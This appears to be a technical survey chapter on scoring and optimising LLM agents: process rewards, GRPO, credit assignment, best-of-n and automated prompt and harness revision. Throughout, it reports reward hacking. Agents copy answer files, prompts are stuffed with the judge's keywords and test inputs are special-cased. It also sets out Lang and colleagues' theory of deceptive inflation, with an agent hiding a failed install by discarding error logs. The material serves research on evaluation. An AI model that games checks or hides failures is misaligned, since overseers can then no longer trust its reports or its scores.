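A single reward at the end of a run becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026). In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small model failed in 96.5% of its runs early in training, but 72.2% of the actions in the failed runs were informative, for example because they made progress on the task. A process score can use that information. The evaluator takes a step and everything before it and returns a score, such as the probability that the step is correct. A combining rule then reduces the step scores to one number for the run.

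That rule can decide which run wins. In this invented example, each rule chooses a different trace:

| Trace | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with one bad step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 4.70 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Short, with one doubtful step | 0.6, 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Steady | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The long trace has the highest sum, the short one the highest product and the steady one the highest minimum. If the agent adds a harmless step with a score of 0.9 to any of these traces, the sum rises by 0.9, the product falls by a tenth and the minimum does not change. An agent can therefore raise a sum of positive scores by adding steps.

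If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole run is free of errors. The minimum score requires fewer assumptions about how errors are related. It gives an upper limit on that probability, because a run cannot be more likely to be flawless than its weakest step is to be correct. In earlier work on choosing between finished solutions, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the product worked well for weighted voting and the minimum for picking the best of several.

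Adding step rewards can also be equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of its probability of being correct. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so ranking runs by the sum gives the same order as ranking them by the product.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared using the sum of step scores with using their minimum when training a model on mathematics problems. The reward model gave negative scores to wrong steps. In one solution, three planning steps scored well and the calculations that followed scored badly. With summed scores, training made planning more likely and calculating less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average benchmark score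 was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5.

With a rule based on the minimum, the model reached an average of 49.3, but around update 270 it began to get high scores for irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The reward model scored each step without information about whether more steps followed. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the best average to 53.3.

Before training begins, Zhang, Chen and colleagues have a language model list the evidence that an agent should find, the operations it should complete, and the actions that count as invalid. Each of these three categories has a fixed budget, which its items share equally. If a product's price is one of four evidence items and the evidence budget is 1, a step that reveals the price earns 0.25. An agent could then open the same page ten times and earn 2.5, while an agent that found all four pieces of evidence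 once would earn only 1.

To discourage this, a second reward counts each item only the first time. The final step reward is a weighted average of both. With equal weights, the ten visits score 1.375 and the four pieces of evidence still score 1, so an agent can still gain by repeating itself unless the outcome reward or a different weighting offsets that gain. In a simulated web shop, the method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score by 6.0% to 12.6% over competing methods.

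Other recent methods also keep the outcome score. *AttnSR* (2026) adds positive or negative rewards for intermediate steps to the outcome reward. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores intermediate results against the task's conditions and the recorded evidence, since runs with the same outcome can differ on both counts. More frequent feedback helps only if it is accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

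### The best score a projection allows

Whichever rule developers use, the best score under squared error is the average worth of the traces that look the same, E[R(τ) | O(τ)]. To see why, write m(o) for this average when the visible part is o, and let s(o) be any score. Writing R − s(o) as (R − m(o)) + (m(o) − s(o)) and squaring gives, for the traces that look like o,

E[(R − s(o))² | O = o] = Var(R | O = o) + 2(m(o) − s(o)) · E[R − m(o) | O = o] + (m(o) − s(o))²

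The middle term is zero, because m(o) is the average of R among exactly these traces. Averaging over all visible parts leaves

E[(R − s(O))²] = E[Var(R | O)] + E[(m(O) − s(O))²]

The average variance of R given O is the irreducible error of the projection. It does not depend on s, so no scoring rule can reduce it. The other term is zero when s equals m, so no score does better than m. Since E[m(O)] = E[R], J_obs equals J with m as the score, and the evaluation error Δ is zero.

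But this holds only for the policy that produced the data, as with the refund agent that learned to ignore its eligibility check. Written out for a policy π,

m_π(o) = Σ P_π(τ) R(τ) / Σ P_π(τ)

where P_π(τ) is the probability that π produces τ and both sums cover the traces with O(τ) = o. An update leaves m unchanged if it multiplies the probability of each trace by a factor that depends only on its visible part, because the factor cancels. Updates to an agent's weights or prompt have no such restriction, so they can make a score fitted to the old data go stale.

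Suppose that before training, half of an agent's logs contain warnings. The agent succeeds in 40% of the runs with warnings and 80% of the runs without them, so the evaluator scores these runs 0.4 and 0.8. The success rate J and the average score J_obs are both 0.6. Training then favours logs without warnings, and the agent learns to suppress warnings without fixing what caused them. Now none of the logs contain warnings, but only 20% of runs succeed. The evaluator still scores each run 0.8, so J_obs has risen to 0.8 while J has fallen to 0.2.

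Among silent logs, the irreducible error is 0.16 both before and after training, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. The mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.52 because the score is still 0.8 when it should be 0.2, and the square of that gap is 0.36. Fresh labels would lower the score to 0.2 and bring the mean squared error back to the irreducible 0.16.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this dependence into their definition of a proxy. They require a proxy reward to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, high average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive as people normally do, but the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy. Reward hacking can occur even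 when m is fitted perfectly. The covariance of m with R on the original data equals the variance of m, so m qualifies as a proxy whenever it varies at all, and the silent logs are then a case of reward hacking.

Scores become unreliable at different rates during training. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited at regular checkpoints in medical training runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found no deterioration over 80 updates. Throughout training, about 19% of the patches that passed the original tests failed the researchers' additional tests.

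### LLM judges in self-improving loops

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops in which one language model rewrote prompts and others graded the results. Nine of the ten test suites concerned legal and commercial documents, and the tenth concerned code quality. All the models came from one family and most suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the study documents failures without measuring how common they are. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure in four classes, although the catalogue has twelve entries:

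| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Leniency towards tidy-looking work; treating cosmetic faults as worse than serious ones; rejecting correct reasons in unfamiliar words; choosing a score before giving reasons |
| Metric and software | A default score for unreadable output; a crash on correct answers in an unexpected format; a word-overlap threshold that rejects correct quotations |
| Reference labels | Labels that an import error reversed; an expected answer that no sound analysis would give |
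| Reward hacking | Reading stored answers; matching the judge's wording; fitting a small calibration set |

In one suite, the judge compared the agent's reasons with a reference explanation and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with standard phrases containing those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

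An optimiser can also turn a single wrong label into a lasting fault. In one case, an import error had marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked its mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Other agents found files with the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, but 68.1% of them when they had no access to tools or stored results. The team noticed the copying because the agents passed a badly written case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent would do if it analysed the text honestly.

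Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge, but four revisions of its instructions failed to raise its exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. In that single run, the judge matched the reference scores on three more of the 54 repositories than the original judge had. A model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories, after calibration against human experts.

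In Wahi's current system, fixed checks and a fresh test run can overrule the LLM reviewer that approves prompt changes. In about fifty iterations, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of them, and all six lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

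## How the score changes the agent

Developers can use the score to train the model's weights, to select the best runs, or to guide a language model that reads the traces and rewrites the agent's prompt, tools or surrounding code.

### Weights

The standard way to train weights on a score is the policy gradient. Let θ stand for the weights and P_θ(τ) for the probability that the agent produces trace τ. The average score is

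J_obs(π_θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) R_obs(O(τ))

Only P_θ(τ) depends on the weights, and its slope equals P_θ(τ) times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of the average score is therefore

∇J_obs = E[R_obs(O(τ)) · ∇ log P_θ(τ)]

The logarithm turns the probability of a trace into a sum, with a term for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote and a term for each response from the environment. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, which leaves

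∇J_obs = E[R_obs(O(τ)) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)]

where aₜ is a token and hₜ is everything that came before it in the run. The algorithm samples some runs, multiplies each run's slope by its score, and moves the weights in the direction of the total.

The policy gradient formula does not use the slope of R_obs, so a pass-or-fail test suite works as well as a smooth score. The policy's own probabilities provide the slope that zero-one loss lacked in the spam filter. The policy gradient does not recover the information that O discards.

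Subtracting the same baseline from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all traces must still add up to one, and a good baseline reduces noise. The score minus the baseline is the advantage. Many algorithms train a separate value model to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, drops that model and normalises scores within a batch, as *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes. In its usual form, the agent attempts the same task several times, and run i gets the advantage

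Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r is the list of scores and sd is their standard deviation.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example makes four attempts. Two are trace A, the real fix that passes four of five tests. One is trace B, which special-cases the test inputs, and one is trace C, which fixes the bug but deletes a user's file.

| Run | Score from tests | Advantage | True worth | Advantage if worth were the score |
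|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.98 |
| A again | 0.8 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.98 |
| B | 1.0 | +1 | 0.1 | −1.26 |
| C | 1.0 | +1 | 0.3 | −0.70 |

Training on the test results pushes every run in the wrong direction. The normalisation also hides how small a difference was. If B and C had scored 0.81, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. But an evaluator that overrates every run by the same amount does no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Errors damage GRPO training when they differ between runs of the same task.

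GRPO applies a run's advantage to every token the agent wrote during that run. In trace C, both the tokens that repair the bug and the command that deletes the file get an advantage of +1.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for a score. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites coding agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins such a run, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as that call.

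Over enough runs, these mistakes average out. The expected push on an action depends on how much higher the agent scores, on average, after taking it than after acting as it usually would from the same point. Deleting the file has no effect on the tests, so the pushes towards and away from it cancel in the long run. With a handful of attempts per task, they may not cancel, and an accidental habit from a lucky run can spread. Even unlimited runs would not discourage the deletion, because it does not change the score.

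A more precise approach gives each step its own credit. *Turn-level Reward Assignment via Credit Estimation for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes earlier work that defines a step's reward as the change it makes in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. Write Vₜ for that probability after step t. Then

creditₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

and the credits add up to the final value minus the starting value. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.5 chance of success, and the chance after each of its four steps is 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The credits are +0.3, 0, −0.6 and −0.2, so the third step gets most of the blame. A step that changes nothing earns nothing, so the agent cannot raise its total by padding the run, as it could with a sum of positive step scores.

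The probabilities are hard to obtain. Developers can restart the agent many times from each intermediate point and count successes, which takes a lot of compute, or train a model to predict them, which adds another source of error. If success means a high visible score, accurate credit also rewards the step that exploits the evaluator. In trace B, the line that recognises the test inputs would get a large positive credit, and the agent would probably learn the trick sooner than if the whole run received a single score.

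*VETTA* (2026) divides credit further, among the words of a single action. Its example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text commands. To look at a book under a lamp, the agent went to a desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. These three turns received advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method then adds a correction to the turn's advantage for each token, and the corrections average to zero over the agent's whole response. In the last action, "desklamp" gained 0.421, for a total of 2.296. In the pickup, "take" gained 0.180 but "from" lost 0.695. The word "from" is presumably just part of the command's syntax, so its correction is hard to read as a measure of its contribution to success.

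### Selection

Best-of-n draws n runs from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling keeps only the runs whose scores pass a threshold.

Suppose again that the coding agent produces A in 60% of runs and B and C in 20% each, and that a program picks the run with the best test results out of every four, breaking ties at random. The program returns A only if all four runs are A, which happens 13% of the time. The average score of the returned runs rises from 0.88 to 0.97, while their average worth falls from 0.62 to 0.29. Rejection sampling that requires all five tests to pass would discard every A run, so half of the accepted runs would be B and half C, with an average worth of 0.2.

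Selection can return only what the policy already produces. If a certain exploit appears in 0.5% of runs, a set of 16 candidates contains it about 8% of the time, and a set of 1,000 contains it more than 99% of the time. Wahi cites a general limit on how far best-of-n moves behaviour:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

KL divergence measures how much the distribution of returned runs differs from that of the original policy. When the agent returns the highest-scoring of n runs, the divergence is at most 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. If the scores contain random error, the highest of many scores tends to be partly due to luck.

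Selecting runs does not change the agent itself unless developers train it on the selected runs. In the first update, training the agent to imitate accepted runs pushes its weights in the same direction as a policy gradient that scores accepted runs 1 and rejected runs 0.

### Revising prompts, tools and code

Many developers cannot change the weights of the model they use, but they can change the tools it calls. In *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent's functions, or tools. Instead of a numerical loss, they used a language model that read the agent's execution history and results, then added, revised or removed functions. The program undid any change that lowered accuracy on the training tasks, and it stopped after several failed attempts in a row. On GAIA, a set of real-world questions, this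 method raised a GPT-4 agent's test accuracy from 16% to 23%.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, take the comparison with neural network training further. In an ordinary network, a forward pass produces an output, a loss measures its error, and backpropagation computes how each weight should change. AutoSaddler treats an agent's run as the forward pass and the task outcome as the loss. It has no equivalent of backpropagation, so language models diagnose the failures, propose a change and test it. They modify the harness, which here means the prompt, the tools and the code that controls the agent's loop. One cycle works as follows:

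1. The current harness runs on a small batch of training tasks, and the system records the outcomes and traces.
2. A diagnosis agent reads the traces and the harness code, infers the root cause of the failures and writes a patch. It has no access to the evaluation code or benchmark data.
3. The patched harness runs on the same batch. The patch counts as an improvement only if the average score rises.
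4. If it does, the patched harness also runs on a separate set of development tasks.
5. A reflection agent compares the traces from before and after the patch. It sorts the tasks into fixed, regressed, still failing and still passing, and records the lessons even if the patch failed.
6. Another agent reads the history of all versions and combines parts of them into the next harness.

The first pass through the training tasks concentrates on patches to executable code, and later passes concentrate on wording. When the budget runs out, the system returns the harness with the highest development score, and the researchers test it on held-out tasks.

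The separate development tasks mattered more than any other part of the design. On GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone and its apps, the full system raised success from 53.0% to 62.0%. A version without development tasks or reflection fell to 50.6%, below the harness it started from. This version once added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. The share of previously solved development tasks that failed then rose from 8% to 22%. The patch had helped on its own batch, and this version didn't check its effect on other tasks.

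Edits to wording and edits to code each repaired a little over half of the failing tasks in a batch, but wording edits broke 17% of the tasks that had previously passed, compared with 8% for code edits.

*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents STRACE, a system that shortens the traces. A language model first reads the agent's code and lists which modules use another module's output or decide whether another module runs. STRACE groups similar failures and keeps a few examples of each. It then works backwards through the dependencies from the point where a failure appeared and drops every step that could not have influenced the failure. It uses the remaining steps, called a causal slice, to write a general rule for the prompt of the module at fault.

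Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, consider a company that maintains tools but does not control the agents that use them. A coding agent reads stored traces and their results, then edits the tools' descriptions and, where permitted, their code. It does this in a single pass, without rerunning the agents. For example, a telephone company's tool might report a customer's data usage and limit. The coding agent could edit it to also return the remaining data, so that the agent using the tool doesn't have to calculate it.

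The table compares success rates on held-out tasks. GEPA revises prompts, Meta-Harness edits harness code, TextGrad derives written feedback from full traces, and ToolObserver revises tool documentation.

| System | Benchmark | Before | After | Best competing optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler | GAIA2 | 53.0% | 62.0% | 54.6% (GEPA) |
| AutoSaddler | SWE-Bench Pro, software issues | 37.3% | 46.9% | 42.5% (GEPA) |
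| AutoSaddler | Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 43.3% (Meta-Harness) |
| STRACE | HotpotQA, questions across documents | 37.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% (GEPA) |
| STRACE | WebArena, tasks on websites | 10.8% | 23.7% | 17.3% (TextGrad) |
| STRACE | VeruSAGE-Bench, proofs about Rust code | 42.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% (GEPA) |
| AT-AT | τ²-bench-verified, airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 55.8% (ToolObserver) |
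| AT-AT | τ²-bench-verified, retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 76.1% (GEPA) |
| AT-AT | τ²-bench-verified, telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.7% (ToolObserver) |

Some of these gains are less certain than they look. Terminal-Bench's test set had only 40 tasks, so AutoSaddler's ten-point gain there amounts to four tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each τ²-bench task 30 times, and only the telecom gain was statistically significant. When they repeated the experiment with five different models as the agent, none of the changes in success was significant, and success on telecom tasks fell slightly.

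### Diagnosis from a trace

A failing score indicates that something went wrong. The trace may also show that a tool rejected a date because the agent wrote it in the wrong format, which suggests a specific repair. AT-AT's results support the value of this evidence. The optimiser raised telecom success to 36.8% with access to past traces, but only to 30.4% without it.

With enough sampled runs, the policy gradient gives the correct slope of J_obs, even if J_obs is the wrong goal, but a diagnosis has no such guarantee. Park and colleagues describe feedback derived from traces as inferred and fallible, which is why AutoSaddler tests every patch before relying on it.

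A common mistake is to repair the part of an agent where a failure appeared instead of the part that caused it. In one analysis by Chang and colleagues, 12 of 25 failures originated in an earlier module than the one where they surfaced. One agent called the same repair module until it ran out of time, although the fault lay with the controller that had chosen that kind of repair. It is unclear how much finding such causes contributed to STRACE's gains. On 50 tasks, removing the search for causes lowered success from 56% to 54%, a difference of one task. Adding false links to 10% of the dependency list raised success to 62%, so differences of a few tasks may be chance. Removing the step that filters out redundant failures lowered success more, to 46%.

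Sometimes the trace does not contain the cause of a failure. Zhu and Pu found that language models may name one anyway. An optimiser that acts on such an answer can edit a part that works.

An optimiser may also detect a problem that the score does not measure. If the evaluator of trace C reads only test results but the optimiser reads the full log, the optimiser can detect the deleted file and write a rule against such deletions. That rule would not change the test results, so it would not count as an improvement under AutoSaddler's third step. Showing the optimiser more of the trace therefore helps little with hidden side effects if the same narrow score determines which patches are kept.

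Ravichandran and colleagues report a case in which the score rose but the work did not improve. They applied AT-AT to three tool servers at Netflix, where it could edit only the tools' descriptions. A run scored 1 if it completed the task, and otherwise half the share of its tool calls that returned no error. On a server for searching the company's chat channels, the average score rose from 22.3% to 35.1%, but the agent completed none of the five test tasks before or after the edits. Failed calls fell from 73 of 121 to 37 of 86, which made runs cheaper, while a separate measure of answer quality fell slightly. An optimiser that could also edit the tools' code could raise such a score by making a tool return an empty result instead of an error.

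### Reward hacking across the three routes

Wahi compares how reward hacking arises through weights, selection and persistent text such as prompts. The comparison draws on mathematics, published findings and a small numerical example, but includes no new experiments on language models.

| | Weights | Selection | Persistent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour within reach | Potentially anything the model can represent, if training finds it | Only what the policy already samples | Whatever the fixed model does in response to the new text |
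| What persists | The new weights | The scorer and the selection procedure | The text, for every run that reads it |
| What people can inspect | The weights, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and their scores | Every changed line, though not its effect |
| Usual limit | Data, computation, distance from the original policy | Number of candidates | Length, number of edits or examples |

A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so training rarely creates a behaviour that was impossible before. But training can turn a behaviour that would not have appeared in a million runs into a routine one. A prompt cannot change the weights, but one short instruction can change behaviour on every task, so limiting a prompt's length does not limit its effects.

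If the difference between score and true worth always lies within a range of width M, a policy at KL divergence d from the original satisfies

|Δ(π) − Δ(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2)

where π₀ is the original policy. In the coding example, the score minus the worth is −0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C, so M is 1. For best-of-4, d is at most 0.64, and the evaluation error can grow by at most 0.56. It actually grows by 0.42, from 0.26 to 0.68. Developers can apply the same inequality to a prompt only if they measure how far it shifts the agent's behaviour, because a count of edits does not supply d.

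A policy that moves further from the original does not necessarily have a larger evaluation error. Wahi gives an example in which the original policy produces three worthless outputs with equal probability. Two correctly score 0 and one scores 1 by mistake, so the policy's evaluation error is one third. A policy that moves far from the original (d = 0.28), towards an output that correctly scores 0, has a smaller error. A policy that barely moves (d = 0.013) but produces the overrated output 40% of the time has an error of 0.4.

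In a second example, Wahi calculates how three simplified methods respond to two scoring faults. The example has five possible outputs, with an average true worth of 0.31 under the original policy. The first method stands in for training and can shift probability freely between outputs. The second is best-of-n. The third stands in for a prompt with a size limit and can shift probability only in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount.

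When the scorer overrates two rare outputs, free redistribution first raises the true average to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as optimisation continues. Best-of-n reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. The limited method cannot concentrate on the rare outputs and ends at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of all runs, the limited method falls to 0.04, and the others also get worse. These stand-ins refute the idea that a limited method is always safer, but they don't show how often real prompts or training runs fail.

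Wahi's comparison of weights, selection and text holds the agent's environment fixed. A patch that gives an agent access to the file system may be a single line of text, but if the files include an answer key, the patch mainly changes the task. Some edits that AutoSaddler and AT-AT make to tools and control code also change what the agent can do or observe, so the comparison covers them only partly.

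Developers often combine the routes, and an exploit can pass from one to the next. Suppose a revised prompt raises the frequency of a top-scoring exploit from 0.5% to 5% of runs. A best-of-16 procedure would return it 56% of the time instead of 8%. If developers train the model on the selected runs, more than half of those runs will contain the exploit, and the agent may keep using it after they restore the old prompt and stop selecting. Wahi therefore recommends evaluating the combined system even when developers have checked each part.

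## What optimising a partial view rewards

Training, selection and prompt revision all favour the version of an agent with the highest average score. If that version is not the most valuable one, it came first because the evaluator scored some versions too high or too low. A short calculation shows how large these errors must be.

### The evaluation-error inequality

Let π* be a policy with the highest true worth J, and let π_obs be a policy with the highest average score J_obs. No policy scores higher than π_obs, so

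J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*)

The average score of any policy is its true worth plus its evaluation error, J + Δ. Substituting this on both sides and rearranging gives

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

The right-hand side is the true worth that developers lose by optimising the score. The left-hand side is how much more the evaluation error favours the policy they get than the policy they wanted, and it must be at least as large as the right-hand side. Li and colleagues state the inequality in this form and credit it to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

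The coding agent's score is the share of tests it passes. A policy that always produces trace A, the real fix that fails one test, has a true worth of 0.9 and a score of 0.8, so its evaluation error (score minus true worth) is −0.1. A policy that always produces trace B, which special-cases the test inputs, has a true worth of 0.1 and a score of 1.0, so its error is 0.9. Moving from A to B lowers true worth by 0.8 but raises evaluation error by 1.0, so the score rises by 0.2.

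The inequality holds for any task, evaluator or training method. It also holds for any two versions of an agent, as long as the first scores at least as high as the second, so it applies when a developer chooses between two prompts. If the evaluation errors of all policies lie within a range of width M, the policy with the highest score is at most M worse than the best one.

Because the inequality compares two errors, the winning policy need not look better than it is. Lang and colleagues give an example, illustrated here with invented numbers. An agent has four options, worth 10, 6, 4 and −100. The evaluator cannot tell the 10 from the −100, or the 6 from the 4, and considers both members of each pair equally likely, so it scores each option in the first pair −45 and each in the second 5. If the option worth 4 also carries a small risk of ending in the −100 result, the option worth 6 has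 the highest average score. The evaluator underrates that option by 1 and the best option by 55.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate the two directions in which an evaluator can be wrong. For a single trace, the overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(τ) = max(0, R_obs(O(τ)) − R(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, R(τ) − R_obs(O(τ)))

At most one of them is above zero for any trace. Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages over the traces that a policy produces. Then Δ(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π), and the inequality becomes

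[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

If π_obs is truly worse than π*, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one of the brackets must be positive too. Either the evaluator overestimates π_obs more than π*, or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues name these two outcomes:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average score.
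- A policy shows overjustification, relative to a reference policy, if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true worth.

Their theorem takes π* as the reference. Suppose that π_obs does not have the highest true worth and π* does not have the highest score. Then π_obs has a higher score and a lower worth than π*, so a positive first bracket means deceptive inflation and a positive second bracket means overjustification. At least one bracket is positive, so π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

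The definition of deceptive inflation follows a philosophical account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. It applies even if the agent intends nothing, as long as training favours behaviour that makes the evaluator overrate the work.

Overjustification takes its name from a finding in psychology that people can come to depend on an external reward for work they once did without one. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the adviser learns more about what the student did, but the meeting is less useful. Similarly, an agent that pads its log with proof of its diligence shows more of what it did but is less useful.

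Both effects can concern events the agent did not cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a run starts at random in one of several states, and the evaluator can't distinguish a bad starting state from a good one. A useful step from the bad state would reveal where the agent started, so optimising the score can lead the agent to skip that step and hide its bad start. If the rewards are reversed, the agent takes a harmful step to show that it started in a good state.

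### The assumptions behind the theorem

The algebra requires only that training finds a policy with the highest J_obs. To show that training would find one, Lang and colleagues model reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the agent trains on scores from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons.

In their model, an evaluator who sees o forms a belief B(τ | o), the probability of each trace that could lie behind it. The score is the worth that the evaluator expects:

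R_obs(o) = Σ B(τ | o) R(τ)

The evaluator chooses between two runs with the Bradley–Terry probabilities described earlier, computed from these expected values. The learning algorithm, however, treats each choice as a judgement of the whole trace. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers R_obs, up to an added constant, and uses it as if it were R.

This step requires deterministic observations, meaning that each trace always produces the same visible part. The observations can still be ambiguous, since many traces may produce the same log. The assumption fails if the evaluator reads randomly chosen excerpts. How often the evaluator prefers one trace to another is then an average over the possible excerpts, and the fitted scores need not equal the evaluator's average expectation.

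The belief can be any probability distribution, but it must not change with the policy. If an evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, their estimate for each log would be the true average worth of the runs that produce that log. J_obs would then equal J, as it did for the freshly fitted score m in the discussion of scoring rules. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the evaluator would have to know how the agent behaves before judging it.

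Real people do not choose in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. Lang and colleagues call the assumption that they do optimistic, and construct a case in which no set of preferences would make the agent's best option the only winner. The version here uses invented numbers. Result X is worth 0. Results Y and Z are worth 0.5 and 1 but look identical to the evaluator. The agent's first option always leads to X and its second always leads to Y. Its third leads to Z nine times in ten and otherwise to X, so it is the best, worth 0.9 on average. If the evaluator scores the shared appearance of Y and Z above X, the second option wins because it never leads to X. If the evaluator scores it below X, the first option wins. If the scores are equal, all three options tie.

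The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It does not cover an agent's own reports, because the observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment. An agent that manages a user's savings can also raise its score by writing that they have grown.

### An agent that can hide a failed installation

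In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent must install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of the output. Once the drivers are in place, the agent has three main options:

- It can stop, which adds nothing to the log.
- It can install CUDA with normal logging, which records either a success message or an error.
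- It can install CUDA and send error messages to a location that discards them, so that a success appears in the log but a failure does not.

A log that ends after the drivers could therefore mean either that the agent stopped, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure.

Installing only the drivers is worth 1 in total, and installing both packages is worth 11. A visible failure brings the total to −4. A hidden failure is worse by a penalty r, which is 1 in the calculations below, so its total is −5. The silent log then scores

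(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−5) = 1 − 6p_H

The table works out the three options for two settings that Lang and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Setting | Action | True worth J | Average score J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs in 50% of attempts, p_H = 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| | Normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
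| CUDA installs in 10% of attempts, p_H = 0.9 | Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| | Normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Discard errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

In the first setting, the best policy installs CUDA with normal logging, but a policy that discards errors gets the highest score, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, discarding errors lowers true value by 0.5 and raises evaluation error by 1.5.

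Whether the agent gains by hiding an error depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. A successful installation looks the same with either kind of logging, so only failures matter. A visible failure scores −4 and a silent log scores 1 − 6p_H, where p_H is the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log hiding a failure. Hiding the error therefore scores higher whenever p_H is below 5/6, or below 5/(5 + r) for a general penalty r. An evaluator who considers a hidden failure four times as likely as an innocent stop (p_H = 0.8) still rewards the agent for hiding it. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback with many values of r and p_H, the behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

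In the second setting, installation almost always fails, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the suspicious evaluator scores that choice −4.4, because it looks like a hidden failure. The agent instead attempts the installation with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This overjustification lowers true worth by 3.5. A developer who audited only the winning policy would find its score perfectly accurate, because the evaluation error is in the score of the option the agent rejected.

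Stopping is the right choice in this setting, but discarding errors scores higher whatever the value of p_H, so neither more trust nor more suspicion would help. A hidden failure looks exactly like a stop, and an occasional success adds a visible 11.

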